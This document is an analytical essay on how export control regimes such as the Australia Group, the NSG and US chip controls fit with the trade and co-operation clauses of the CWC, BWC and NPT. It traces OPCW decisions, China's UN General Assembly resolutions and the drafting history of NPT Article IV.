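Before any state had signed the Convention, the members concluded that their group still had a role. In November 1992 a British member of parliament asked whether signatories should remain subject to the group's controls. According to Hansard (1992), the official record of debates, the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg confirmed that the group had undertaken to review its work for consistency with the Convention. He added that Britain would try to ensure that "we maintain effective controls", and did not mention removing them. In December the members agreed that the group had a "continuing and important role" in harmonising controls, as the Australia Group (1993) recalled after its meeting the following June. Governments signed the Convention in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force in 1997.

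The controls then expanded. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the members worked out a common approach to mixtures containing weapon precursors in May 1994, and revised their lists in October 1995 after revelations about Iraq's biological weapons programme. In June 2002, five years after the Convention entered into force, the group adopted new rules, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *Australia Group Adopts New CBW Export Control Guidelines* (2002) describes. According to the Arms Control Association, these obliged every member to have catch-all controls on unlisted goods and to control technology that firms send abroad by telephone or fax. No export control group had required either before. The list of precursor chemicals had 54 entries when McCormack wrote, and still had 54 in the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, which dates from 1999 or later.

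The members maintain that they have been consistent. At the end of 1994 the Australia Group reaffirmed the statement of August 1992 and declared in the same text that export licensing fulfils Article I and is consistent with Article XI, because it is "focussed solely on preventing assistance to activities banned under the CWC". Shortly before the Convention entered into force, the members called export controls "an essential practical means of fulfilling obligations" under it, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research organisation. The *Background Paper* cites the duty to review national trade rules and, in the next sentence, the members' agreement that the group has a continuing role.

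The importers argue that deciding to keep the controls does not fulfil a promise aimed at removing them. They have the stronger argument on timing, because a review in light of the Convention's implementation could hardly have been complete in December 1992, more than four years before implementation began.

The 1992 undertaking still left the exporters a lot of room. It set no date, it was a political commitment outside the treaty, and it applied only to parties in full compliance, without settling who would judge compliance. The compliance condition has mattered in practice. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and in 2021 the other parties suspended some of its rights over its use of chemical weapons. The Non-Aligned parties and China themselves now welcome access for inspectors to destroy the remnants of the "chemical program of the Assad era", so by their own account a party had kept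 part of its programme. Membership alone did not prove compliance, and an exporter who refused to supply Syria in those years did not breach the 1992 statement.

Syria's record is no reason to control sales to the rest, though. The members could have kept the promise one state at a time, lifting controls for parties with a clean record and restoring them if evidence warranted it. The group's guidelines contain no such exemption, although they make special provision for trade inside the European Union's single market. For other buyers, they contain a commitment, which Brockmann quotes, not to impede trade "that could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons activities or terrorism. This protects much less than Article XI of the Convention, which protects trade according to its purpose. A shipment of thiodiglycol to a genuine dye works qualifies under the Convention, but the guidelines'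 commitment does not cover it, because somebody could always divert it to a weapons programme.

### Three decisions in The Hague

When the group would not remove its controls, the importing states pursued Article XI at the OPCW, where all members of the Convention meet every year in The Hague as the Conference of the States Parties. The Conference has adopted three main decisions on the article since 2005.

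The OPCW's *Full Implementation of Article XI* (2005) dealt mostly with assistance. The Conference asked the OPCW's secretariat to keep lists of voluntary offers of co-operation and requests for it, develop internships, and help experts and trainees attend courses. It also encouraged the parties to exchange chemicals, equipment and information. On the disputed clauses, it decided to "further review all the requirements of Article XI", including those on restrictions between parties and on reviewing national rules, and asked the OPCW's Director-General to continue reporting on the latter. The decision put the importers' concerns on the agenda, but it did not require any government to change a licensing rule or explain a refusal. It also did not settle what makes a restriction "incompatible" or set a date for finishing the review.

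On 6 November 2007 the Non-Aligned parties and China submitted their own proposals, with a plan of action. Three days later the Conference adopted the OPCW's *On the Full Implementation of Article XI* (2007), which has three short operative paragraphs and no plan of action. The Conference asked the parties and the secretariat to continue implementing the 2005 decision, and asked the Executive Council, the smaller body that meets between the annual sessions, to continue "intensive consultations" to develop "concrete measures within an agreed framework". The text omitted the items on restrictions and national rules, which the Conference had singled out in 2005.

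After a two-day workshop in November 2010, the Conference settled on a set of concrete measures in the OPCW's *Components of an Agreed Framework for the Full Implementation of Article XI* (2011). This is the longest of the three decisions and still the governing one. It covers four areas:

- For national capacity, it provides for training in chemical safety and security, help with journal subscriptions, advice on non-toxic substitutes, and laboratory equipment for developing countries, from gas chromatographs to glassware and personal computers.
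- For professional contacts, it provides money to send chemists from developing countries to scientific conferences, and closer relations with industry and non-governmental organisations.
- To improve the OPCW's existing programmes, it adds better evaluation, a database of experts, and a clearing house in the secretariat to match offers of equipment with requests.
- To help parties take part in the "fullest possible exchange", it provides for regional seminars, regular workshops on Article XI and further deliberation in the Executive Council.

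A rule on trade restrictions would belong under the last heading, but that heading contains none. The decision does not mention export licences, supplier groups or the parties' duty to review their trade rules. Its only measure on the movement of chemicals between countries is training for customs and border officials in "best practices for managing risks associated with the transfer of chemicals", a phrase that fairly describes the work of export control officials. The money was to come from the OPCW's existing budget, supplemented by voluntary contributions.

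Over these six years the parties came to use "full implementation of Article XI" mainly to mean technical assistance. A university laboratory benefits from a gas chromatograph and someone trained to run it, and few importing states could have obtained these by winning the argument over the word "incompatible". But technical assistance does not help a dye works that cannot get thiodiglycol. Exporting governments could accept every measure on the 2011 list without changing any of their export controls, which probably explains why the Conference was able to agree on the list.

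### The complaint in 2025 and 2026

The importers still ask for more than assistance. Speaking for the Non-Aligned parties and China at the Conference's November 2025 session, Uganda called Article XI one of the Convention's core objectives and asked for the removal of "any discriminatory restrictions such as unilateral coercive measures" against other parties (Non-Aligned Movement, 2025). It asked the secretariat to report on gaps in carrying out the 2011 decision, and the OPCW's governing bodies to consider, and possibly approve, a list of ideas from the workshops on Article XI. It also urged all parties to take up the proposals of November 2007.

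Uganda repeated most of this to the Executive Council in March 2026. The Non-Aligned Movement (2026) only suggested submitting the list of ideas, which it had requested four months earlier. It also raised a new complaint about the measures to cut off Cuba's fuel supplies from 29 January 2026, which it said affected Cuba's ability to implement the Convention and discriminated against a party. The Conference's next annual session is due in November 2026.

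Neither statement names the Australia Group in its passages on Article XI, and the one example of a discriminatory restriction is "unilateral coercive measures". Diplomats use that phrase for economic sanctions, which a government imposes to put pressure on another state and which may cover any goods, whereas export licensing concerns particular goods and buyers. The words "any discriminatory restrictions" are wide enough to include the group's controls, but a delegate unfamiliar with the history would take the speech for a complaint about American sanctions.

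This may be partly because India belongs to both the Non-Aligned Movement and the Australia Group. A text that attacked the group by name would have attacked one of the states for which Uganda was speaking. China does not have this difficulty because it is outside the group. In the nuclear field, however, China belongs to a supplier group and defends it.

Sanctions can also create an access problem that has little to do with industrial development. In November 2025 the bloc objected to restrictions that keep help from people injured by chemical weapons, arguing that they violate the Convention's "letter and spirit". The claim is narrow but strong, because the Convention contains separate undertakings on assistance to victims and no exporter has argued that medicine for people injured by mustard gas should be hard to obtain.

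Much of the rest of both statements is about money. The bloc complained that the OPCW had moved considerable sums out of its programme for international co-operation and assistance since 2018. It proposed a special fund that could keep the programme's unspent money, and asked that the regular budget pay for the OPCW's work in Africa. These requests follow the logic of the 2011 decision, which turned Article XI into a programme of assistance and so made its budget the natural subject of dispute.

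### Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention

Importers make the same complaint under a third treaty, the BWC, which bans biological and toxin weapons and entered into force in 1975. Under Article X, parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents, and to implement the Convention in a way that avoids hampering one another's development. Three of the Australia Group's five common lists now concern biology, covering equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. A public vaccine institute can therefore buy a large fermenter from a member country only under an export licence. Non-Aligned states regard such controls as a breach of Article X, while the Australia Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* cites Article III, which obliges parties to prevent transfers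 that might help anyone to make biological weapons.

The importers' legal position is weaker under the BWC than under the CWC, because the BWC's Article X contains no undertaking about restrictions and no duty to review trade rules. They also can't argue that international inspection should satisfy an exporter, because the BWC has no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW. Its parties spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding instrument on verification, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A vaccine institute therefore has no way to get an international finding that would reassure a doubtful exporter.

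At the end of 2022 the BWC's review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. Its tasks include a mechanism for international co-operation and assistance under Article X, a mechanism for reviewing developments in science and technology, and the old question of compliance and verification. More than three years later the parties had completed neither mechanism. In its 2026 statement the Australia Group encouraged progress on both, and on compliance and verification. The members' support for the co-operation mechanism suggests that they do not expect it to affect their licences. The verification work could eventually matter more to a buyer such as the vaccine institute. If the treaty had an inspection system, importing states could argue, as they already can for chemicals, that a state which has opened its plants to inspectors has earned the right to trade.

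## The General Assembly campaign and its extension to semiconductors

Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopt their final documents by consensus, so a single exporting state can block any sentence about supplier groups. The United Nations General Assembly decides by vote, with one vote for each member, so a resolution can pass even if every large exporter opposes it, although it is only a recommendation. China took the importing states' argument to the Assembly in 2021.

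China's draft, "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security", went first to the First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament before the Assembly votes. China Times reported in *中國首度在聯合國提交軍控決議 獲聯大委員會通過* that China had not proposed and passed an arms control resolution at the United Nations for almost thirty years. Before the vote, China's envoy, Geng Shuang, said that governments had set up the export control groups with good intentions but often abused them. When China submitted a second draft in 2022, its representative Li Song told the committee that the core language came from the Non-Aligned Movement, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*.

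It is odd that China champions that language, because China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and other states expect it to co-operate under Article IV.

### What changed between the texts

The Assembly has adopted four of these resolutions, in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The table compares the first three. For 2021, it uses the text that passed the First Committee, which China's foreign ministry published in *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021). The other two texts are the UN General Assembly's 2022 and 2024 resolutions, both titled *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*.

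| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on exports | "Undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries "persist" | As in 2021 | "Undue and increasing restrictions" on exports to member states, especially developing countries |
| Supplier groups | Should be "open to participation by all States" and ensure "no restrictions" on peaceful goods that developing countries need | As in 2021 | Should be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" and ensure "no undue restrictions" on such goods |
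| Right to take part in exchange | "In accordance with relevant international obligations" | No such limit in that paragraph | As in 2022 |
| Next step | The Secretary-General collects states' views and reports | States continue their dialogues | States continue their dialogues and explore ways forward, "such as formulating guiding principles as appropriate" |

The first two texts contained the strongest demands on the supplier groups. The NSG takes its important decisions by consensus, so if it were open to every state, a government that wanted centrifuges could join and block the rule against selling them. The words "no restrictions" would have ruled out even a licence condition on goods for peaceful purposes that a developing country needed for its development. By 2024 China had dropped both demands. A group that is "inclusive, in line with its mandate" can still admit only exporters and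 hold more briefings for other states.

In 2024 the Assembly sharpened its complaint, singling out "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and objecting to attempts to impose them through "non-proliferation control arrangements", a phrase that covers the supplier groups. It also described the harm as falling on member states in general rather than on developing countries, so China does not have to argue about whether it still counts as a developing country. None of the texts defines "undue", which the treaty parties also left undefined in their 2010 action plan.

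On guiding principles, the Assembly only encouraged states to keep talking and offered such principles as an example of where the talks might lead. It named no body to draft them and set no deadline. Readers have tended to overstate this passage. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's announcement of a seminar on the resolution, *The UN discussion on technology transfers and 'peaceful uses'* (2024), described the resolution as calling on states to formulate guiding principles.

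### The votes

The Assembly adopted the first resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The second passed by 94 to 53, with 28 abstentions, and the third by 105 to 53, with 24. The number of votes against stayed at 53, and China gained most of its new votes from states that had previously abstained or did not vote.

SIPRI (2024) found that fifteen states that had not voted yes in the second vote did so in the third. Only two of them, Liberia and Nauru, had voted against in 2022. Seven had abstained, including Brazil, Colombia and Botswana, and six had not voted. Four earlier supporters, including Côte d'Ivoire and El Salvador, no longer voted yes, so the net gain was eleven.

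Brazil is the most interesting of the fifteen because it belongs to the NSG and to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile technology, and was just finishing a term as chair of both. In 2022 its delegate said that Brazil, as a developing country, favoured any initiative protecting the right to exchange materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, but Brazil then abstained. It voted for the milder 2024 text. Argentina, which belongs to all the supplier groups, went from abstaining to voting against. SIPRI does not explain the change, but a new Argentine government took office in December 2023 and moved the country's foreign policy much closer to that of the United States.

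Other members of the groups are divided too. Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa have voted in favour every time, while India and Mexico have abstained. South Africa has also chaired the NSG, so a vote for the resolution evidently doesn't commit a government to leaving a supplier group or even obstructing one. SIPRI found few if any signs that the resolutions had harmed the groups' work, and thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine had done far more damage, because the groups that include Russia need its consent. SIPRI was worried about a slower effect. Many states outside the groups have copied the groups' control lists into national law, often with foreign help, and might stop doing so if the argument at the General Assembly grows more bitter.

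In 2022 the opponents spoke mostly about evidence. The United States, Britain and the European Union said that nobody had shown the restrictions to be undue, and the American delegate cited the Secretary-General's report from that year, which the first resolution had requested. Canada added that it saw no benefit in creating a new non-proliferation system.

The 2024 resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's session of autumn 2026. The First Committee approved a new Chinese draft on 31 October, Beijing time, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that the draft urged states to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their international obligations, much as the earlier texts had. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Wan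 and Cao (2026) quote another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that it had again passed with a high vote. He gave no figure, so it is unclear from his account whether support has grown beyond the 105 votes of 2024.

Guo began with artificial intelligence, which none of the three earlier texts names. He said that the technological gap between North and South was widening, and he condemned the abuse of export controls to build a "technological iron curtain".

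### The link to chip controls

SIPRI reports that many states and commentators see the campaign as an attempt to discredit the controls that the United States, alone or with allies, has placed on exports to China of advanced semiconductors, the machines that make them, and quantum computers. The United States says such technology would strengthen the Chinese military. It argues that it must treat any export to China as a possible delivery to the defence industry, because China's policy of military–civil fusion aims to give the armed forces the benefit of civilian advances. American officials have also spoken of using export controls to stay ahead of other countries, which makes it easier for China to argue that the military concern is a pretext.

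The Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), written for that year's vote, supports this reading. It accuses "a certain country" of wanting to rebuild CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. It also answers two of that country's defences. To the claim that export controls affect less than one per cent of world trade, it replies that this one per cent is the cutting-edge equipment needed to catch up. To the claim that officials refuse only a single-digit percentage of licence applications, it replies that most of the refused applications come from developing countries. The first reply is fair, since the share of trade by value is a poor measure of how much a missing machine matters. The ministry offers no numbers for the second.

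The timing fits the American explanation less well. China introduced its first draft in the autumn of 2021, about a year before Washington adopted its broad controls on advanced chips, though the United States had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips by then. A quarrel between two powers also cannot explain why more than a hundred governments voted in favor. SIPRI thinks China drew on wider grievances among developing states about the supplier groups, and perhaps even more about national controls and sanctions.

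The campaign targets supplier groups, but the chip controls that trouble China most did not come from one. Exporters would normally agree on a common list of electronics in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group for conventional arms and dual-use goods. However, Russia is a member and has reportedly vetoed recent additions to the group's lists, so the United States and its allies have acted outside it. Even if the Assembly persuaded every supplier group to admit new members, the American rules on chips would not change.

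### From three weapons treaties to electronics

All the texts of 2021 to 2024 recall the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the two conventions on biological and chemical weapons, each of which protects exchange in its own field. If a university orders a few thousand AI chips to train a translation model for the languages of its region, and the exporting government refuses a licence, the university's government can find nothing in the three treaties about the order. It would have a slightly stronger case if the chips were for simulating a reactor core, because they might then count as equipment for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. But only a small part of computing is for nuclear energy, and the same chips could be running something else the next day.

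China avoids the difficulty by rewording the right. In the resolutions, the Assembly recognises that every state has an "inalienable right" to join in the "fullest possible exchange" of goods and information for peaceful purposes. The wording comes almost entirely from Article IV, but it drops the reference to nuclear energy and replaces "all the Parties" to the treaty with all states. In Article IV, "inalienable" describes a liberty, but the resolutions apply it to exchange, which requires a willing seller. They also omit the treaty's undertaking to facilitate the exchange, which accompanies the right to take part in it.

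The general right therefore rests on the resolutions themselves, and General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind member states. States sometimes argue that repeated resolutions show a rule of customary law emerging, which would bind without a treaty, but this is hard to maintain when 53 states vote against each time, including the United States, Japan and others whose firms make the chips and the machines used to produce them. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice similarly declined to find a customary ban in resolutions that had passed against substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions.

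The operative part helps an importer of chips even less. It urges states "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken", a phrase that follows Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. States can at least dispute what they have undertaken on chemicals, but the three treaties contain no obligations on chips, so a refusal to export chips cannot be incompatible with them. An importer would have to rely on some other obligation, most likely in trade law, under which China has complained to the World Trade Organization.

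China seems aware of the problem, because it has begun to base the right on development instead. The 2024 working paper says that peaceful use is "not a byproduct of fulfilling the non-proliferation obligations" and that states need it to realise their right to development. The ministry lists electronics and communications, along with nuclear energy, biology and chemistry, among the fields in which all countries must have access to technology. The Assembly partly adopted this position that year, acknowledging that all countries are entitled to benefit from science and technology and mentioning the right to development.

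This argument covers chips without a strained reading of any treaty, but it also covers vaccines, jet engines and anything else that helps a country grow, and it identifies no state that has to supply them. It also gives up the importing states' best point, which is that non-nuclear parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty renounced nuclear weapons, opened their plants to inspectors and were promised co-operation in return. A state that buys AI chips has made no such commitments, so an exporter may reasonably ask what the access is in exchange for. Importing states would have an answer only under an agreement in which they accepted limits on their own computing or inspection of it.

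Some governments have preferred to address AI directly. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI that excludes military uses. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the sponsors, including Belarus and North Korea, called for wider access for developing countries and warned against a monopoly of a few companies and states. The vote was 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while CNews gives 42. The draft attracted fewer supporters than China's general text had two years earlier.

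### China's own export controls

China was building its own export control system while it asked the Assembly to condemn undue restrictions. In 2026 SIPRI described how an Export Control Law of 2020 and later regulations brought Chinese lists closer to those of the supplier groups, as critics in the West had long wanted. Since 2023, though, China has required licences for rare earths, the technology for processing them and a growing list of other critical materials. China has a near-monopoly on several of these materials. The controls go well beyond the groups' specifications and include materials that few governments regard as dual-use.

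Some of China's export controls named a country. In December 2024, the month the Assembly adopted the third resolution, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In October 2025 it extended its controls on certain materials to foreign companies re-exporting them from third countries, a practice it had criticised the United States for. It then suspended the extension for a year after an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi. In January 2026, during a quarrel over the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, it banned exports of dual-use items and critical materials to military users in Japan.

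China denies any contradiction. Its commerce ministry said the measures against Japan were meant to curb "remilitarization" and the possession of nuclear weapons, and that the mineral controls are meant to keep Chinese materials out of foreign weapons that could threaten China. The 2024 working paper had already accepted that states have a sovereign right to control dual-use goods "as necessary", and stated that the resolution never denied this right. On this view, China objects only to the abuse of controls, and its own controls are a proper use of that right.

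That defence is consistent, but Washington can make it too, since American officials also say they are keeping their technology out of a rival's weapons. If a government's own claim about its security is enough to justify a restriction, "undue" excludes nothing and the resolutions do not apply to chips or gallium. If it is not enough, both countries must pass some test, and the working paper suggests one. It cites with approval the Wassenaar Arrangement's commitments not to target any state or group of states and not to impede genuine civil trade. The American chip controls and the gallium ban are both hard to reconcile with the first commitment. The ban also fails the second, since it covered civilian as well as military buyers in the United States. China could call the ban retaliation, which is how SIPRI describes much of China's recent practice, but retaliation is a different justification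 from national security and needs its own argument.

The inconsistency damages China's standing as a sponsor more than it does the case. Pakistan and Egypt, which also spoke for the 2022 resolution, have no monopoly on rare earths, and their complaint about suppliers does not depend on China's conduct. China's controls may even give them grounds to complain about China too. China's licensing rules for critical materials mostly apply to buyers everywhere. In a 2025 survey, European importers reported long waits, unclear procedures and demands for details of how they would use the goods, including photographs of their production lines. A small manufacturer in a developing country would have to complete the same forms, probably with fewer staff.

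## The suppliers' case

Exporting governments seldom deny that importing states have treaty rights, but they dispute what those rights oblige others to do. Their best evidence comes from the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when other governments spent about ten months seeking firmer promises on trade from the United States and the Soviet Union and got only part of what they wanted.

### The drafting of Article IV

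The United States and the Soviet Union, co-chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, presented identical drafts to it on 24 August 1967. Shaker (2016), the diplomat who presided over the 1985 review conference, traces the wording from draft to draft in a history he first published in 1980. The sentence on the "inalienable right" hardly changed. Brazil twice tried and failed to extend it to nuclear explosives for civil uses. The sentence on trade began as a right to take part in the exchange of information. It did not mention goods or require anyone to provide them.

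Nigeria wanted to replace this right with a duty, so that parties would "undertake to facilitate" the exchange. Its delegate reasoned that an exchange needs a partner, and that the right meant little if the states able to fulfil it did not have to take part. He wanted states to have a claim on others, whereas the draft gave them something closer to a freedom to take part. The Americans at first saw no need for the change, and held that any such obligation had to be a general one. In May 1968 they accepted "undertake to facilitate" and kept the original right alongside it.

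Italy wanted assured supplies because it relied on imported fuel and had struggled to get German coal during the Second World War. In August 1967 it proposed that the nuclear-weapon states commit to transferring certain amounts of fissile material to the others. Delegates praised this plan but never seriously examined it. In February 1968 Italy proposed an amendment assuring the supply of nuclear material for peaceful purposes, and many non-nuclear-weapon states supported it. A history of American arms control policy, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) declassified, records Washington's objections that the amendment would have permitted transfers without safeguards, contrary to Article III, and was otherwise redundant because that article already protected trade from being hampered. The superpowers added "equipment" and "materials" to the treaty's clause on exchange but left out the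 assurance.

Mexico proposed the sentence on co-operation, under which parties in a position to help would "have the duty to contribute" to peaceful applications elsewhere. The Mexican delegate called this a true legal obligation, but conceded that it was "imperfect and general" and that its practical significance would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. The superpowers then softened the wording to "shall also co-operate in contributing". The concession is strong evidence for the suppliers because it came from the clause's own sponsor, a developing country.

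Article IV does not specify which states owe help or which should receive it. Shaker found that being "in a position" to contribute was relative, so the same country could owe co-operation to one state and expect it from another. He also found no agreed list of developing countries, and took the word "especially" to mean that even states outside the treaty might receive some co-operation. A state relying on the article to import centrifuge parts would therefore have to specify the seller, the item and its own entitlement, because the text does not.

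The wording of Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions, also supports the suppliers. In May 1968, at Mexico's suggestion, the drafters strengthened it so that each party undertakes to take appropriate measures "to ensure" that others receive the benefits. On ordinary nuclear trade, they settled that month for the weaker "facilitate". The United States did not think even "to ensure" committed it to much. Its Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1970 that Article V set no particular level of effort and no timetable.

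According to Goodman, several countries also proposed amendments to spell out rights to fuel-cycle technology, but none entered the treaty. During the talks, the United States said that the promise to facilitate exchange would not override existing laws and policies, including export controls and intellectual property rights, or compel anyone to supply. Goodman treats these American statements as authoritative because Washington and Moscow jointly drafted the text and decided how to answer amendments. That may put too much weight on one of the two drafters, but the statements did give other governments notice of the American position.

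Japan received the clearest notice. In November 1967, months before the treaty opened for signature, an American team visited Tokyo to answer questions about the draft. An Atomic Energy Commission official told the Japanese that the treaty would not ban research and development on uranium enrichment. He added that the United States would not disclose information about its gaseous-diffusion plants, which enriched uranium, because they were directly linked to weapons development. The exchange was confidential, though, and is not evidence of what other governments understood.

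At a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in September 1968, after the treaty's text was final, Switzerland was still seeking "effective access" to technology that the nuclear powers had kept secret, above all enrichment. The conference only invited those powers to inform the IAEA from time to time about the possibility of declassifying such information. A supplier can argue that Switzerland would not have needed to ask if Article IV had already entitled it to the technology. Spain's delegate, however, told the conference that withholding the information was contrary to the article's spirit. By the end of the 1970s Italy and Switzerland were both members of the London suppliers' group, and their reading of Article IV may have changed along with what they could export.

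The importers' best reply is that every change to the trade sentence between August 1967 and May 1968 strengthened it, and that the United States itself called the result "a commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and others able to contribute. The US negotiator, William Foster, had also rejected the Italian amendment on the ground that Article IV's undertaking to co-operate already covered the supply of nuclear materials.

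That second point weakens an argument suppliers often make. If drafters reject an amendment because they think it unnecessary, the rejection does not show that they opposed the idea. To satisfy Italy and others, the sponsors also added a paragraph to the General Assembly resolution commending the treaty, which says that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials and equipment. Foster's statement and the resolution do not specify the quantity, the price or the seller, so they do not turn the general duty into an obligation to fill particular orders. But they make it difficult to argue that the duty requires nothing. Shaker, whose history Goodman cites for the suppliers' reading, thought that the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which restricted exports of sensitive technology, ran counter to the letter and spirit of Article IV.

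### Duties to control exports

Suppliers argue that the treaties require export controls, while importing states describe the controls as something the suppliers added. The drafters of Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty closely linked its ban on supply without safeguards to the protection of trade, and both appear in the compromise that the Soviet delegate offered on 1 September 1967. His text protects international exchange of nuclear material and equipment "in accordance with the provisions of this Article", words that remain in the treaty. On this reading, the trade that parties must avoid hampering is trade that already meets the safeguards condition.

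The fullest recent statement of the position is *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper by the Vienna Group of Ten for the 2026 review conference. Despite the group's name, the paper has eleven sponsors, all states without nuclear weapons, including Australia, Canada, Ireland and Sweden. They asked the conference to repeat the 2010 call for exports not to assist weapons development even indirectly, and described compliance with the treaty's non-proliferation and verification requirements as a precondition for co-operation. They also described the inalienable right as one that states exercise in conformity with Articles I, II and III. Article IV mentions only the first two, although the parties accepted the longer formula in 1995. Article III requires safeguards, so under the longer formula a state that breaches its safeguards agreement would lose the protection of the right.

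The paper also disputes the importers' premise that safeguards should satisfy any exporter. The Vienna Group holds that the IAEA can give credible assurances about undeclared material only if a state also has an Additional Protocol. In 2024, 142 states had one in force. If a state has no protocol, an exporter with a duty not to assist a weapons programme, even indirectly, has to look beyond what inspectors can check. The group therefore urged all states to make a protocol a condition of new supply.

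For chemicals the duty is broader. Article I of the CWC forbids a party to assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do what the Convention prohibits. Article VI requires each party to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are transferred only for permitted purposes. The Australia Group cites both articles in *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), a collection of the group's main texts from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. The duty to "ensure" is demanding. If officials let a firm ship thiodiglycol to a dye works without asking who owns the works, and the chemical is later used to make mustard gas, they can't show that they met it. On the Convention's twentieth anniversary, the Australia Group (2017) declared that harmonised controls help its members to fulfil their obligations "to the fullest extent possible".

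In June 2026 the Australia Group's members repeated their concern at the alleged use of chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukraine, and renewed their call for strict controls on exports of it. Chloropicrin is also a soil fumigant. The Convention lists it in Schedule 3, so parties, including Russia, may trade it with one another subject mainly to reporting. If the allegation is true, an exporter who relied on Russia's membership alone could have supplied a chemical weapon while following every rule on scheduled chemicals. The members also welcomed a report of 24 May 2026 in which the head of the OPCW described a significant find of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment in Syria. OPCW inspectors had worked there for most of the time since Syria joined the Convention.

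The Australia Group's secretariat makes a poor argument in its WTO chapter. It maintains that Article XI of the CWC recognises the eradication of illicit trade as necessary for legitimate trade, and so accepts export measures taken to implement the Convention, but the article contains no such statement. Article XI's opening reservation and the word "incompatible" do leave room for controls, but Articles I and VI are a much stronger basis for them.

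United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have export controls, even if it belongs to neither the supplier groups nor the treaties. The Vienna Group calls the resolution's role essential. The Australia Group offers its published lists as a convenient way to comply, and has a standing offer to help any state meet its obligations under the chemical and biological conventions. Suppliers infer that export controls can no longer be improper in themselves, since Egypt and Indonesia must have them as well as Germany.

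Importing states can answer that the resolution expressly leaves rights under the three weapons treaties unchanged, and that it was aimed mainly at terrorists and other non-state actors. A duty to run a licensing system does not determine which licences a government must refuse, and nothing in these texts requires it to refuse exports to a fellow treaty party against which it has no evidence.

### The confidence to sell

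Suppliers also claim that controls increase trade. A licensing office can itself only delay or stop a sale, so the claim holds only if sellers would sell less without one.

A chemical firm that receives its first order from the dye works knows little more about the buyer than its address. The firm has no intelligence service and cannot tell from an invoice whether the thiodiglycol is going into textile dye. If the factory turns out to be a front, the firm may be prosecuted and will certainly get bad publicity. A careless firm would sell to anybody, but a cautious one would decline the order or sell only to customers it has known for years, which would hurt genuine newcomers in poor countries. When the firm applies for a licence, officials compare the order with what their government knows and may obtain the buyer's assurance about use and resale. If they approve, the firm can ship with far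 less risk. The 2005 volume from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls similarly argues that licensing makes companies less likely to supply a weapons programme unwittingly and incur severe penalties, and so gives them greater confidence to trade.

The Australia Group's guidelines, in the version printed there, tell officials what to weigh. They should deny a transfer if they judge that the goods are intended for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. The factors include:

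- any record of clandestine or illegal procurement by the parties to the sale
- whether the stated use is appropriate
- whether the user has diverted earlier purchases, and can store the goods securely
- how effective the export controls of the buyer's own country are

A legitimate dye manufacturer can provide evidence on most of these, such as its production figures, storage tanks and past orders. Governments may also speed up licences for destinations with "consistently excellent" non-proliferation credentials, so an importing state can improve its firms' prospects by introducing its own controls. Montenegro declared in 2025 that it would follow the guidelines, as did Albania.

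Governments also have a reason to coordinate, because without a common list a weapons programme can buy from the country with the weakest controls. Several countries introduced licensing requirements for weapon precursors in April 1984, before the Australia Group existed. Their rules differed in scope and application, and buyers tried to exploit the differences, so Australia proposed a common approach a year later.

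A reactor runs for decades, but a party can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and its safeguards agreement under the treaty lapses when it leaves. A nuclear supplier must therefore consider a buyer's future governments as well as its current one. The Vienna Group of Ten wants anything a state acquired under Article IV to remain under safeguards after withdrawal, and encourages suppliers to write contracts that require such items to be dismantled or returned. The bill to leave the treaty that Iranian members of parliament introduced in March 2026 shows why a supplier might insist on such a clause. The clause lets a supplier sell to a country whose politics it cannot predict, though enforcing the return of a working reactor would be difficult.

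The Australia Group plenary of June 2026 agreed that effective national controls provide the "confidence, trust and assurance" needed to make trade in sensitive dual-use items possible. The Vienna Group describes controls as "central to enabling cooperation" in peaceful nuclear energy. Neither document compares trade with and without controls, so the claim that controls enable trade rests on how plausible the reasoning is.

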